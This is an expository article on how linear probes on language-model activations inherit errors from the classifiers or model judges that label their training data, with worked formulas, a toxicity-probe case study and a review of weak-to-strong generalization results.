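# Testing whether a probe tracks its labeling classifier or the intended concept, using examples where classifier and humans disagree

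## What does a probe learn when a classifier supplies its labels?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a comment is toxic or whether an answer is true. Researchers use probes to study what information a network contains, and developers use them to monitor deployed language models. Training a probe requires hundreds or thousands of labeled examples, and the labels often come from another classifier rather than from people. A probe that scores well on such labels may have learned the property itself, or it may have learned to reproduce the labeling classifier's output, including its mistakes. Only examples where the labeling classifier and human annotators disagree can distinguish these two possibilities.

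### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of numbers, h, which the next layer takes as input. These vectors are called activations or hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, h has 4,096 entries. People usually can't interpret a single entry, but if the vectors for toxic texts lie mostly on one side of a plane and those for other texts mostly on the other, a very simple classifier can separate them.

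A linear probe is that simple classifier. It computes the score

s = w · h + b₀

where w holds one weight for each entry of h and b₀ is a constant. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. Training by logistic regression means choosing w and b₀ to make the following penalty, the cross-entropy, as small as possible on average over the training examples:

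−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the example's label, 1 or 0. The penalty is small when p is close to y and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. The penalty depends on toxicity or truth only through y. Training uses wrong labels the same way as correct ones, so if y is wrong for an example, it pushes the weights towards the wrong answer for that example.

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, since a probe takes a reading without changing the network. Their labels were the image classes the networks had been trained to predict, but they pointed out that one could fit a probe to any other set of labels, and most later work uses other labels.

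Probes have since become practical detectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own small calculation. Their best probes came close to the accuracy of a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work contributed to monitoring that Google now runs on Gemini. Many of those probes are more elaborate than the formula above, passing the activations through a small neural network first or giving some tokens more weight than others, but they all have the same difficulty with labels.

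A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can fit its training labels almost perfectly without learning anything general. The standard safeguard is held-out testing, which means training the probe on part of the labeled data and scoring it only on the rest. The score is usually accuracy or AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Held-out testing catches memorisation but not bad labels, because the held-out labels normally come from the same source as the training labels. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) states that the AUROC figures for its detectors of false answers measure agreement with an automatic labeling procedure.

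### Why software does the labeling

The labeler is the automatic classifier or language-model judge whose outputs serve as a probe's training labels. Researchers usually use one because there are too many examples to label by hand. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict from a model's activations whether its step-by-step reasoning on a mathematics problem would reach the right answer. They collected 10,000 training examples from each of three problem sets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini mark the answers. Master's students, paid €16 an hour, marked only the test sets of 1,000 answers each. If each answer took two minutes, having the students mark the training data as well would have taken 1,000 hours and cost €16,000 for that one model. When Afzal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second model, GPT-4o mini marked the test sets too.

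The second model needed new labels because it had written new answers. Each probe belongs to one model, and when the probe is meant to judge that model's own output, the text to be labeled does not exist until the model produces it, so older collections of human-labeled text cannot supply the labels. Fujikawa and Sato worked with three models, four question-answering benchmarks and a set of long factual answers, and generated five responses to each question. They judged hand annotation infeasible at that scale and used GPT-5 mini instead. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, collected about 15,000 answers from LLaMA-2-7B and trained their probes on Mistral-7B's verdicts, with no human annotation of the answers.

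Labeling toxic text can also harm the annotators. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, an article by the makers of a widely used toxicity classifier, cites a 2019 report that Facebook's moderators risked post-traumatic stress disorder from repeated exposure. People who label research datasets see the same kind of material, though presumably far less of it.

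People still label some of the data. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity specialists curated and labeled the short attack prompts, along with harmless requests that look like attacks. Kramár and colleagues suspect that errors in even these labels explain some of the poor scores.

### A toxicity probe from start to finish

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) studied whether a language model can be trained to satisfy a probe without ruining the probe as a detector. They first needed toxicity probes, which they built in a typical way.

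Wehner and Fritz started with Civil Comments, a collection of roughly two million public comments from online discussions, and kept only comments already rated toxic. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, to respond to each one. They used a version without safety training because the safety-trained version hardly ever produced toxic replies. For each reply of up to 64 tokens, they recorded the activations at every layer for each token and averaged them across tokens, which gave one vector per layer.

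A toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, scored each reply from 0 to 1. Wehner and Fritz labeled replies that scored 0.5 or more "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic". They fitted a logistic regression for each layer on 500 replies labeled this way. They kept layer 20, which had the best AUROC on validation data, and then chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 50 held-out replies.

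The resulting probes scored well, with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.97 in a model that had undergone ordinary further training on toxic comments, though this figure comes from a single run. But Wehner and Fritz used the RoBERTa classifier's labels to train the probe, choose its layer and set its threshold, and they describe no human labels for Gemma's replies. An AUROC of 0.96 therefore means that the probe ranks replies much as the classifier does.

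The classifier also measured the outcome of the main experiment. It classified the original Gemma's replies as toxic for 23% of test prompts, compared with 11% after training on preferences from the classifier's scores and 14% after training on preferences from one probe. Because the classifier supplied the training signal for the 11% model and also evaluated it, the three-point gap between the two trained models is weak evidence about which one a human reader would find less toxic.

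Wehner and Fritz also trained ten probes, each on a different set of 500 replies, and compared their weight vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Small samples account for some of that spread, but quite different directions in activation space can still fit one classifier's labels, and a good score alone does not show whether a probe tracks hostility or, say, swearing.

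Swearing is a realistic worry here. Wehner and Fritz cite Detoxify, a set of classifiers from the content-moderation company Unitary, as the source of their labeler. According to the card for Detoxify's English RoBERTa model, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a comment containing profanity or insults is likely to be classified as toxic whatever its tone or intent. In Scientific American, Detoxify's makers give the example "I am tired of writing this stupid essay". Detoxify scores it at 99.7%, but at 0.05% without the word "stupid".

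These scores derive indirectly from human judgments. Each comment in the classifier's training data usually had no more than ten human annotators, though some had far more. Annotators called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier learned to predict their ratings of human-written comments. Wehner and Fritz then applied it to replies written by Gemma, which none of those annotators had seen.

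### Labeler, human reference label and concept

The concept is the property a probe is meant to detect. Researchers can't observe it directly in a text, so they approximate it with a human reference label, which they derive from human annotations using a stated rule. For example, the rule could label a reply toxic if at least half of ten annotators call it toxic. The labeling classifier's output is distinct from both the concept and the human reference label. All three agree on most texts, so it is easy to use one word, "toxic" or "correct", for all of them.

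Fortune (2017) relayed a finding by the technology site Engadget that Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rated the sentence "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic. With a cutoff of 0.5, a labeler of this kind would label it "toxic". The sentence is a plain self-description, and annotators who applied the definition above would surely call it non-toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced mistakes of this type to training data in which words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. Suppose a probe's training labels contain many such mistakes. A model's activations may well carry the information that a text mentions gay people, and weights that pick up this information will lower the cross-entropy because they help predict the labels. The probe would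 then partly detect identity words, and this would raise its measured accuracy on held-out labels from the same labeler.

Truth labels can fail in a different way. Suppose a model is asked whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and it replies that it probably does not, as far as studies have shown. A human annotator marks the answer correct, but an automatic judge may mark it incorrect because it stops short of a flat "no". Fujikawa and Sato found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels. The correct answers that it marked as incorrect were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. A probe fitted to such verdicts could learn to detect hesitant wording along with falsehood. Fujikawa and Sato write that a probe could learn "the judge's idiosyncrasies" in place of factual error.

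Human reference labels can also fail to match the concept, in ways that depend on the concept. Whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis doesn't depend on what annotators believe, so ten annotators can agree and all be wrong. The annotators of Detoxify's training data used a definition of toxicity based on how people are likely to react to a comment. Under that definition, annotators' reactions are direct evidence of toxicity, but they usually come from only a few readers, who may differ from the people in the discussion.

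The disagreement set consists of the examples on which the labeler's label differs from the human reference label. Both sentences above would belong to such a set. With yes-or-no labels, the probe's answer on each example in the set must match either the labeler or the humans, but not both. Outside the set, the labeler and the humans give the same answer, so the probe's answer can't show whether the probe tracks the labeler or the humans. Testing on the disagreement set therefore shows only whose answer the probe gives when the two differ.

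The test has to compare the classifier's labels with human labels. Salehmohamed and colleagues study answers on which two automatic labels conflict, one from the Mistral judge and one from a procedure that matches text against reference answers. Such conflicts can identify doubtful labels but not determine which label is right, and they suggest human validation of these cases as a next step.

In Afzal and colleagues' data, students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% of 1,000 test answers from AQuA, a set of algebra problems, 94.8% of 1,000 from a set of Chinese school exercises, and 93.4% of 1,000 from a set of olympiad problems. The disagreement sets therefore contain about 91, 52 and 66 answers. A probe that reproduced GPT-4o mini's verdict on every algebra answer would still score 90.9% against the students' labels.

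## Why is accuracy on the labeler's own labels not enough?

A probe that exactly copied GPT-4o mini would score 100% on GPT-4o mini's own labels instead of 90.9%. For a less exact copy, the gap between the two scores depends on the probe's answers where the labeler is wrong, and either score can be the higher one.

### Splitting the score

Take a test set with yes-or-no labels, and count the human reference label as correct for the moment, although human labels contain errors too. Three quantities fix both scores:

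- e is the labeler's error rate, the share of test examples that it mislabels.
- a is the share of the labeler's correct labels that the probe matches.
- b is the error agreement, the share of the labeler's mistakes on which the probe gives the same wrong answer.

Labeler agreement is the share of test examples on which the probe gives the labeler's answer. It is the figure a paper reports when the labeler also labels the test set, and it counts matches on correct and incorrect labels alike:

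labeler agreement = (1 − e)a + eb

Concept accuracy is the share of examples on which the probe gives the correct answer. Its first term is the same. Where the labeler is wrong and only two answers exist, the probe is correct exactly when it departs from the labeler, which happens on a share 1 − b of the mistakes:

concept accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

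labeler agreement − concept accuracy = e(2b − 1)

Since b lies between 0 and 1, the difference lies between −e and +e. The two scores are equal when the probe repeats exactly half of the labeler's mistakes. The labeler-scored test overstates the probe's accuracy when the probe repeats more than half of them and understates it when the probe repeats fewer.

Suppose a labeler has mislabeled 500 of 10,000 test comments, an error rate e of 5%. Two probes each match 96% of the labeler's correct labels and differ only in how many of the 500 mistakes they repeat.

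| | Probe that repeats 96% of the mistakes | Probe that repeats 4% of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 9,500 correct labels | 9,120 | 9,120 |
| Matches on the 500 wrong labels | 480 | 20 |
| Labeler agreement | 96.0% | 91.4% |
| Concept accuracy | 91.4% | 96.0% |

The labeler-scored test ranks the worse probe first. A developer who trusted it would deploy a probe that gets 860 comments wrong instead of one that gets 400 wrong. This happens with any two probes with the same a but different b, because raising b raises labeler agreement and lowers concept accuracy by the same amount.

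Probes with different values of a can also tie on the labeler's test but differ in concept accuracy. With e still at 5%, a probe with a = 95% and b = 55% has a labeler agreement of 93% and a concept accuracy of 92.5%. Another with a = 97.9% and b = 0 has the same labeler agreement but a concept accuracy of 98%. One probe is guaranteed to have higher concept accuracy than another only if its labeler agreement is higher by more than 2e, here ten points, because each probe's labeler agreement can differ from its concept accuracy by up to e in either direction.

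An image classifier that outscores another on a test set's original labels can score lower than it on corrected labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labeled photographs, by removing correctly labeled test images one at a time to raise the share of mislabeled ones. At certain shares, the ranking of two models on the original labels was the reverse of their ranking on corrected labels. Newer and more flexible models tended to lead on the original labels.

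Very high labeler agreement can be a bad sign. If a probe disagrees with its labeler on only 1% of examples and the labeler is wrong on 5%, the probe repeats at least four fifths of the labeler's mistakes, and its concept accuracy cannot exceed 96%. In general, the share of mistakes repeated, b, is at least 1 − (1 − labeler agreement)/e, where e is the labeler's error rate. Once labeler agreement exceeds the labeler's own accuracy, each further point of agreement lowers the probe's maximum possible concept accuracy by a point.

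### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a probe can match neither the labeler nor the correct answer. The share of the labeler's mistakes on which the probe is correct then needs its own symbol, c, and b + c can be less than 1. The formula for labeler agreement stays the same, but concept accuracy becomes (1 − e)a + ec. Labeler agreement minus concept accuracy is then e(b − c), which still lies between −e and e. A low b no longer means, as it does with two classes, that the probe is correct on most of the labeler's mistakes, because it may give a different wrong answer on those examples.

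In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a language model's written reasoning and let the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three classes, according to whether the model ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. The first labels came from a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of a correction. A probe trained on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT matched these labels 99.9% of the time. But the rule sometimes found its keywords in the text Jia and Mu had inserted. After they had a language model, Claude Haiku, judge the ambiguous cases, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached only 75.0%. They concluded that the first probe had detected which type of error they had inserted rather than how the model dealt with it.

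Those two figures come from separately trained probes, so their difference does not equal e(b − c). But the 99.9% alone implies that if the rule had mislabeled just 1% of the test examples, the probe would have repeated at least 90% of its mistakes. The true error rate was probably far higher, since a human annotator agreed with the rule on only 65.5% of 200 continuations in a pilot study. At an error rate of 34.5%, the probe would have repeated more than 99% of the mistakes.

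Jia and Mu also used human labels to score a yes-or-no probe that detects only whether the model ignored the inserted error. The probe matched the judge's labels on 78.1% of held-out examples but the human labels on 66.7% of 198 continuations from the pilot. Answering "ignored" every time would have scored 60.6% on those continuations. They regard the gap as about what the judge's errors would produce, because the judge agreed with the annotator on 73.8% of the cases it had decided and 0.781 × 0.738 is about 0.58. That product leaves out cases where the judge is wrong and the probe is right because it disagrees with the judge. If the probe followed the judge equally often whether the judge was right or wrong, a and b would both be 78.1%, and the formula above would give a concept accuracy of about 63%.

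The observed 66.7% is slightly higher, and puts b at roughly 72%. This estimate is loose because the two scores come from different sets of examples, and sampling error in the human-scored figure alone allows values of b from about 60% to 85%. So the probe may have picked up something about the model's behavior beyond the judge's verdicts, but these data are also compatible with a probe that tracks only the judge.

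### What papers check instead

Most papers do not score the probe against people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that researchers who rely on language-model judges usually collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, compute how often the judge agrees with the experts, and then discard the ratings. They typically do not justify the sample size.

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question about an image will contain a hallucination, meaning an invented object or fact, before the model produces any text. GPT-4 labeled the answers to 10,000 image questions by comparing them with reference answers, and *HALP* used those labels for both training and validation. Three experts labeled a stratified sample of 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. The remaining disagreements, about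 six, are consistent with an error rate anywhere between 1.4% and 6.4%.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built linear probes for the abstract concepts of ambition, envy, investigation and democracy. GPT-4o wrote short passages with and without each concept, then relabeled them under a separate prompt. The new labels were 92% to 98% accurate when compared with human labels on 360 to 600 passages per concept.

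Their best figure for GPT-4o's accuracy, 98% for ambition, is probably too high. They refined the prompt until its accuracy on the human-labeled passages exceeded 90%, and they had already dropped passages on which the annotators were unsure or divided, leaving 360 of 397. If GPT-4o did no better than chance on the 37 dropped passages, its error rate on all 397 would be about 6%. An ambition probe at the last layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 92% on GPT-4o's labels, so its accuracy on the concept itself is between 90% and 94% if GPT-4o's error rate is 2%, and between 86% and 98% if it is 6%. Even at 2%, that probe's one-point lead over the layer 15 probe does not establish which detects ambition better.

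Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) checked many more examples in *SpanUQ*. Their probe assigns an uncertainty score to each factual claim in an answer by Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. To make the labels, they sampled 20 more answers to each question and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each answer supported or contradicted the claim. The label is the share of contradictions among the answers that took a position. Five annotators then checked 2,000 claims against outside sources. Their judgments matched the labels on 89.4% of the claims when a label of 0.5 or more counted as "incorrect".

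| Study | Labeler | Human-checked examples | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | 200 | 97% | 6 |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues, ambition | GPT-4o | 360 | 98% | about 7 |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues, envy | GPT-4o | 471 | 93% | about 33 |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues, investigation | GPT-4o | 500 | 92% | about 40 |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues, democracy | GPT-4o | 600 | 92% | about 48 |
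| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, over 20 sampled answers | 2,000 | 89.4% | 212 |

Every agreement figure in the table estimates 1 − e and contains no information about b, because computing it requires only the labeler and the annotators. Researchers could finish this check before training a probe, so a probe that repeats every labeler mistake would have the same validation figure as one that repeats none. Even Fujikawa and Sato, who warn of this risk, validate only the judge, comparing it with human labels on 1,853 answers.

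Zhang and colleagues ask whether their probe imitates its labels, and they acknowledge that a high AUROC on those labels cannot answer this question. Their main evidence is a comparison with annotators, who judged 18.6% of all 2,000 claims incorrect. The annotators judged 10.5% incorrect among the 80% of claims that the probe rated least uncertain, and 6.3% among the least uncertain 40%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the error rate would not fall in this way if the probe had memorized artifacts of the labeling.

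That is true of artifacts unrelated to real errors, but the labels are mostly right, so an exact copy of them would also pass this test, and would do better than the probe did. The 1,562 claims with labels below 0.2 make up 78% of the sample, and the annotators judged only 5.8% of them incorrect. The test therefore shows that the probe's scores carry information about factual error, as the labels themselves do. The probe's scores on the 212 disputed claims would be much more informative, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them separately. They intend their labels to measure the model's uncertainty, not factual error, so the 212 count as mistakes only if someone wants to use the probe as an error detector.

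The estimate of e also depends on which texts the annotators see. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains no hallucination probe, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort answers about invented people and places into refusals and hallucinations. A manual check agreed with Gemini on all 200 randomly sampled answers, but agreement was 83.3% on a stratified sample of 120 with a three-way label. The third category presumably made the task harder, so the sampling does not explain the whole drop, but quoting only the first figure would mislead readers about the judge's reliability.

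### What a small error rate guarantees

Researchers can reasonably defend measuring the labeler's error rate e without measuring b. If the labeler is wrong on 1% of the test examples and the probe agrees with it on 96%, the probe's concept accuracy is between 95% and 97% whatever b is. Checking the labeler once gives the same one-point margin for every probe tested on those labels. A developer who needs only an overall accuracy figure and can tolerate that margin would gain little from measuring b.

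The guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, which many probe papers report instead of accuracy. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are toxic, and the labeler misses 100 of them but makes no other mistakes, so its error rate is 1%. A probe that reproduces its labels exactly has an AUROC of 1 on those labels and a concept accuracy of 99%. Its AUROC against the correct labels is 0.75, because half of the toxic replies rank above every harmless reply and the other half tie with the harmless ones.

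A small overall e is also compatible with a large error rate on one kind of text. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test comments are harmless remarks that mention gay people, and the labeler wrongly flags 100 of these but gets everything else right. e is again 1%. A probe that repeats these mistakes loses only one point of overall accuracy, but it flags half of the harmless comments that mention gay people. Within that group the labeler's error rate is 50%, so the bound is too wide to be useful.

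A labeler with a low overall error rate can also be wrong about much of a rare category. The data of Kogilathota and colleagues include 1,720 questions about relationships between objects, and GPT-4 marked Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers as hallucinations on 0.87% of them, or about 15. If GPT-4 erred on 3% of these questions, as it did in the sample of 200, it mislabeled about 52 answers. All 15 marked hallucinations could then be false alarms, or GPT-4 could have missed about 52 hallucinations, more than three times as many as it marked.

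Jia and Mu found real errors concentrated in this way when two annotators labeled a further 500 continuations. Jia and Mu's labels for whether the model had followed the inserted error to a wrong answer matched the human consensus on 96.2% of cases. They matched on every case in two of the three benchmarks and on 89.7% of cases in the third, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. In 18 cases there, the labels recorded a wrong answer although the model had answered correctly. All 18 came from tasks whose answers are words or option letters, and in 15 of them the answer-extraction software had picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. A probe could learn to repeat such a regular mistake. Nobody has yet checked whether Jia and Mu's probe does, because they have not extracted the activations for these 500 continuations.

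## When does a probe repeat its labeler's mistakes?

Jia and Mu traced most of their 18 wrong labels to a stray letter "A" in the text. A probe can learn to repeat such mistakes because their cause is visible in the text and probably in the activations too, but it can't learn to repeat mistakes that were equally likely on any text. Two labelers with the same error rate e can therefore produce probes with very different values of b, the share of the labeler's mistakes that the probe repeats.

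### Random errors

Suppose a labeler flips the correct label on a share r of all texts, and only chance decides which ones. Among texts with a given pattern of activations, let q be the share that are really toxic. The labeler calls a share

q′ = (1 − r)q + r(1 − q) = r + (1 − 2r)q

of them toxic. If r is below one half, q′ rises whenever q rises, and q′ exceeds one half exactly when q does. With r at 20%, for instance, values of 0%, 50% and 100% for q become 20%, 50% and 80%. A probe that fits the flipped labels as well as possible is less confident than one that fits the correct labels, but it gives the same yes-or-no answers and ranks texts in the same order. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the argument to any number of classes. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) gives a version for a very simple linear classifier, whose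 weights are the average of the activation vectors after multiplying each by its label, +1 or −1. Random flips multiply this weight vector by 1 − 2r, which shortens it but doesn't turn it.

The boundary stays in place only if the labeler mislabels both classes at the same rate. If a labeler misses 60% of toxic texts at random and makes no other mistakes, then q′ = 0.4q. Since q′ never exceeds 0.4, a probe with a threshold of one half would classify every text as harmless. It would still rank the texts correctly, and lowering the threshold would fix the classifications.

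The argument also assumes plenty of data and a suitable training method. A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit every flipped label individually, which lowers its accuracy on new texts. Some methods don't recover the ideal boundary even with unlimited data. In simulations where that boundary was a plane, *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) found that nearest-neighbor classifiers and support vector machines handled flipped labels well when the sample was large, but linear discriminant analysis remained less accurate than the ideal boundary. Flipped labels can also tilt logistic regression's plane somewhat, because its probabilities approach 0 and 1 far from the boundary, whereas the share of positive labels there levels off at r and 1 − r.

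Random errors also imply that b = 1 − a. If nothing in a test text indicates whether the labeler mislabeled it, the probe errs equally often on correctly labeled and mislabeled texts. Its error rate on the correctly labeled texts is 1 − a. With two classes, an error on a mislabeled text means giving the labeler's wrong answer, so the error rate on those texts is b. A probe that matches 96% of the correct labels would therefore repeat about 4% of the mistakes.

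### Systematic errors

Systematic errors are mistakes that features of the text predict. Suppose the training data include 200 harmless comments that mention gay people, and the labeler flags 150 of them as toxic. Suppose also that the activations encode the mention but nothing that separates these 150 from the other 50. The probe then minimizes cross-entropy by giving all 200 a 75% probability of being toxic. It flags them all, repeating the labeler's 150 mistakes and adding 50 of its own. If the labeler had flagged only 50 of the 200, the probe would give each a probability of 25% and flag none, although it would still rank them above other harmless comments. With enough data and flexibility, a probe predicts the majority label among texts with similar activations.

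For a linear probe, which is less flexible, the condition concerns averages. Write y for the correct label, y′ for the labeler's label, p for the probe's probability and h for the activations. The weights that minimize cross-entropy on the labeler's labels make the average of (p − y′)h over the training examples zero. These weights are also best for the correct labels if the average of (y′ − y)h is zero, which means the labeler's errors don't vary with any entry of the activations. Otherwise the errors change the weights. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for logistic regression and several related methods. It gives the example of an image labeler that reports a boat whenever it detects water. If the activations encode water, a boat probe trained on these labels will treat water as evidence of a boat.

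Strictly speaking, random flips break the condition too. A flip always changes a correct label to an incorrect one, so flips correlate with any activation that encodes the concept. But this correlation mostly pulls the probe's probabilities towards one half, as in the formula for q′, without changing its answers.

### Training on corrupted labels and testing on clean ones

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested their account on synthetic pictures, each showing one object with a known shape, color and texture. They trained linear probes for these concepts on the activations of a frozen image-recognition network. They flipped 25% of the correct labels at random for one set of probes and took labels for the others from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, systems that match images to text descriptions.

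| Source of training labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% |

A developer who looked only at agreement with the training labels would choose the probes trained on DINOv3's labels, which are wrong on 42% of cases. For the random flips, e is 25%, and the formula from the previous section gives a b of about 4%. This is close to the 2% that b = 1 − a gives for a probe that is right 98% of the time.

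The three systems' error rates weren't set to 25%, so some of the damage in this comparison may come from more errors rather than more systematic ones. The 85% for Grounding DINO also overstates how well its probes work, since most concepts are absent from any one picture and a probe can score well by answering "absent". When a fixed rule combined these probes' answers to identify the object, it succeeded on 4% of pictures, compared with 3% by chance and 98% with the randomly flipped labels. The errors of all three systems did correlate with the activations, at about 0.14 to 0.16 on average, while the correlations for random flips were close to zero.

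Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of label error at the same error rate. Their classifier, Laya, chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Laya is not a probe, because they fine-tuned the whole network of about 395 million parameters. They corrupted only the training labels and kept the test labels clean. Trained on the original 2,818 examples, Laya reached 86.9% accuracy. Replacing 20% of the labels with a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while using the wrong option that earlier versions of the classifier scored highest lowered it by 7.4 points. At 10%, random replacement had no detectable effect, though a loss of up to 1.7 points remains possible.

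The 86.9% is an average over four training runs, but each result with corrupted labels comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also note that they chose the plausible wrong options with the help of the test examples, which may exaggerate the difference. They add that they can't say whether the extra harm arose because the wrong labels were plausible or simply because they were concentrated on one option per class.

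Random errors can still do harm if a network trains long enough to memorize them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 addition problems, 5% of them with a random wrong sum. After 4,000 training steps, the model had learned the general rule well enough to give the correct first digit on nearly all of the mislabeled problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps it began to memorize the wrong answers, and it eventually reproduced almost all of them. Even then, the correct digit could still be read from a middle layer's activations for about half of these problems, while the same readout gave the memorized wrong digit for about a tenth. The wrong digit became more common than the correct one only at the final layer.

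### Weak-to-strong generalization

The random flips in these experiments are artificial. The best-known evidence on errors made by a real classifier comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study designed as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The small model corresponds to the labeler and the larger one to the probe.

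They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the small model's labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

The share of the performance gap that a larger model recovers is 0 if it does no better than its labeler and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Across 22 language tasks, large models from the GPT-4 family usually beat their labelers, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the models usually recovered only about 10%.

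Burns and colleagues ran some of their experiments with linear probes instead of fine-tuned models, and found similar trends. In one, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, 56.6% of them correctly. The probes used activations from two DINO networks (earlier relatives of DINOv3), which had learned from images without class labels. Probes trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7% accuracy on the smaller network and 64.2% on the larger one, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% for probes trained on correct labels. They therefore closed 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the probes trained on correct labels. To exceed AlexNet's accuracy by that much, the probe on the larger network must have been right on at least 17.5% of AlexNet's mistakes. We can't tell from these accuracies how many of the other mistakes it repeated, because with 1,000 classes it could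 also have chosen a different wrong label.

A second set of probe experiments controlled the kind of error. Burns and colleagues recorded a language model's activations on SciQ, a collection of science questions. For labelers, they trained linear probes restricted to the first k entries of the activation vector on 10,000 examples. They then trained probes on the full vector, using the labelers' labels for another 13,000 examples. A full probe can reproduce its labeler exactly by setting the weights on the remaining entries to zero.

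With these easily imitated labels, the full probes were barely more accurate than their labelers, and they agreed with the labels far more often than the labels were correct. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same, the probes did substantially better than their labels. To mix the two kinds of error, they added random flips to the output of a labeler that used 300 entries. The probes were then about as accurate as the labeler had been before the flips, so the same method, applied to the same training data, averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

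Burns and colleagues then compared several kinds of error on ordinary language tasks, keeping the error rate equal to the small model's. They flipped the labels of random examples, the longest or shortest examples, those on which a well-trained large model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. The recovered gap varied widely between these conditions. Models learned errors tied to length very quickly. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, but with the small model's real errors it often improved at first and then fell as the larger model began to reproduce them.

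In the most extreme experiment, every prompt ended with a remark such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", where "correct" or "incorrect" was the small model's label. The labels were no less accurate than before, but they were now trivial to copy. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A probe could face a milder form of this problem whenever the activations clearly indicate which label the labeler will give. Jia and Mu's probe that matched a keyword rule on 99.9% of cases may be an example, since the inserted text sometimes contained the keywords.

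### How often do larger models copy the errors?

Burns and colleagues also measured b, the agreement on examples that the labeler got wrong. Larger models consistently repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even though all were trained to match the same labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when trained on relatively little data.

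Some of this decline could happen without any change in imitation. The language tasks had two classes, so any error on a mislabeled example counts as repeating the labeler's mistake. A larger model makes fewer errors of its own, so its b would fall even if the labeler's errors were random. But the models did imitate the labeler to some extent. Their agreement with the labeler was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy, which is impossible unless they repeated some of its mistakes.

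The copying decreased when the training penalty included an extra term that encouraged the larger model to make confident predictions of its own, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeler and the largest model, the median gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and most of the change in agreement came from examples the labeler got wrong. The same term hardly helped when the prompt contained the label, where the recovered gap reached only 0.046. It also doesn't transfer directly to probes. Burns and colleagues report that simpler penalties of this kind looked helpful in early probe experiments but gave negative results for heavily unbalanced classes, which are normal in toxicity detection.

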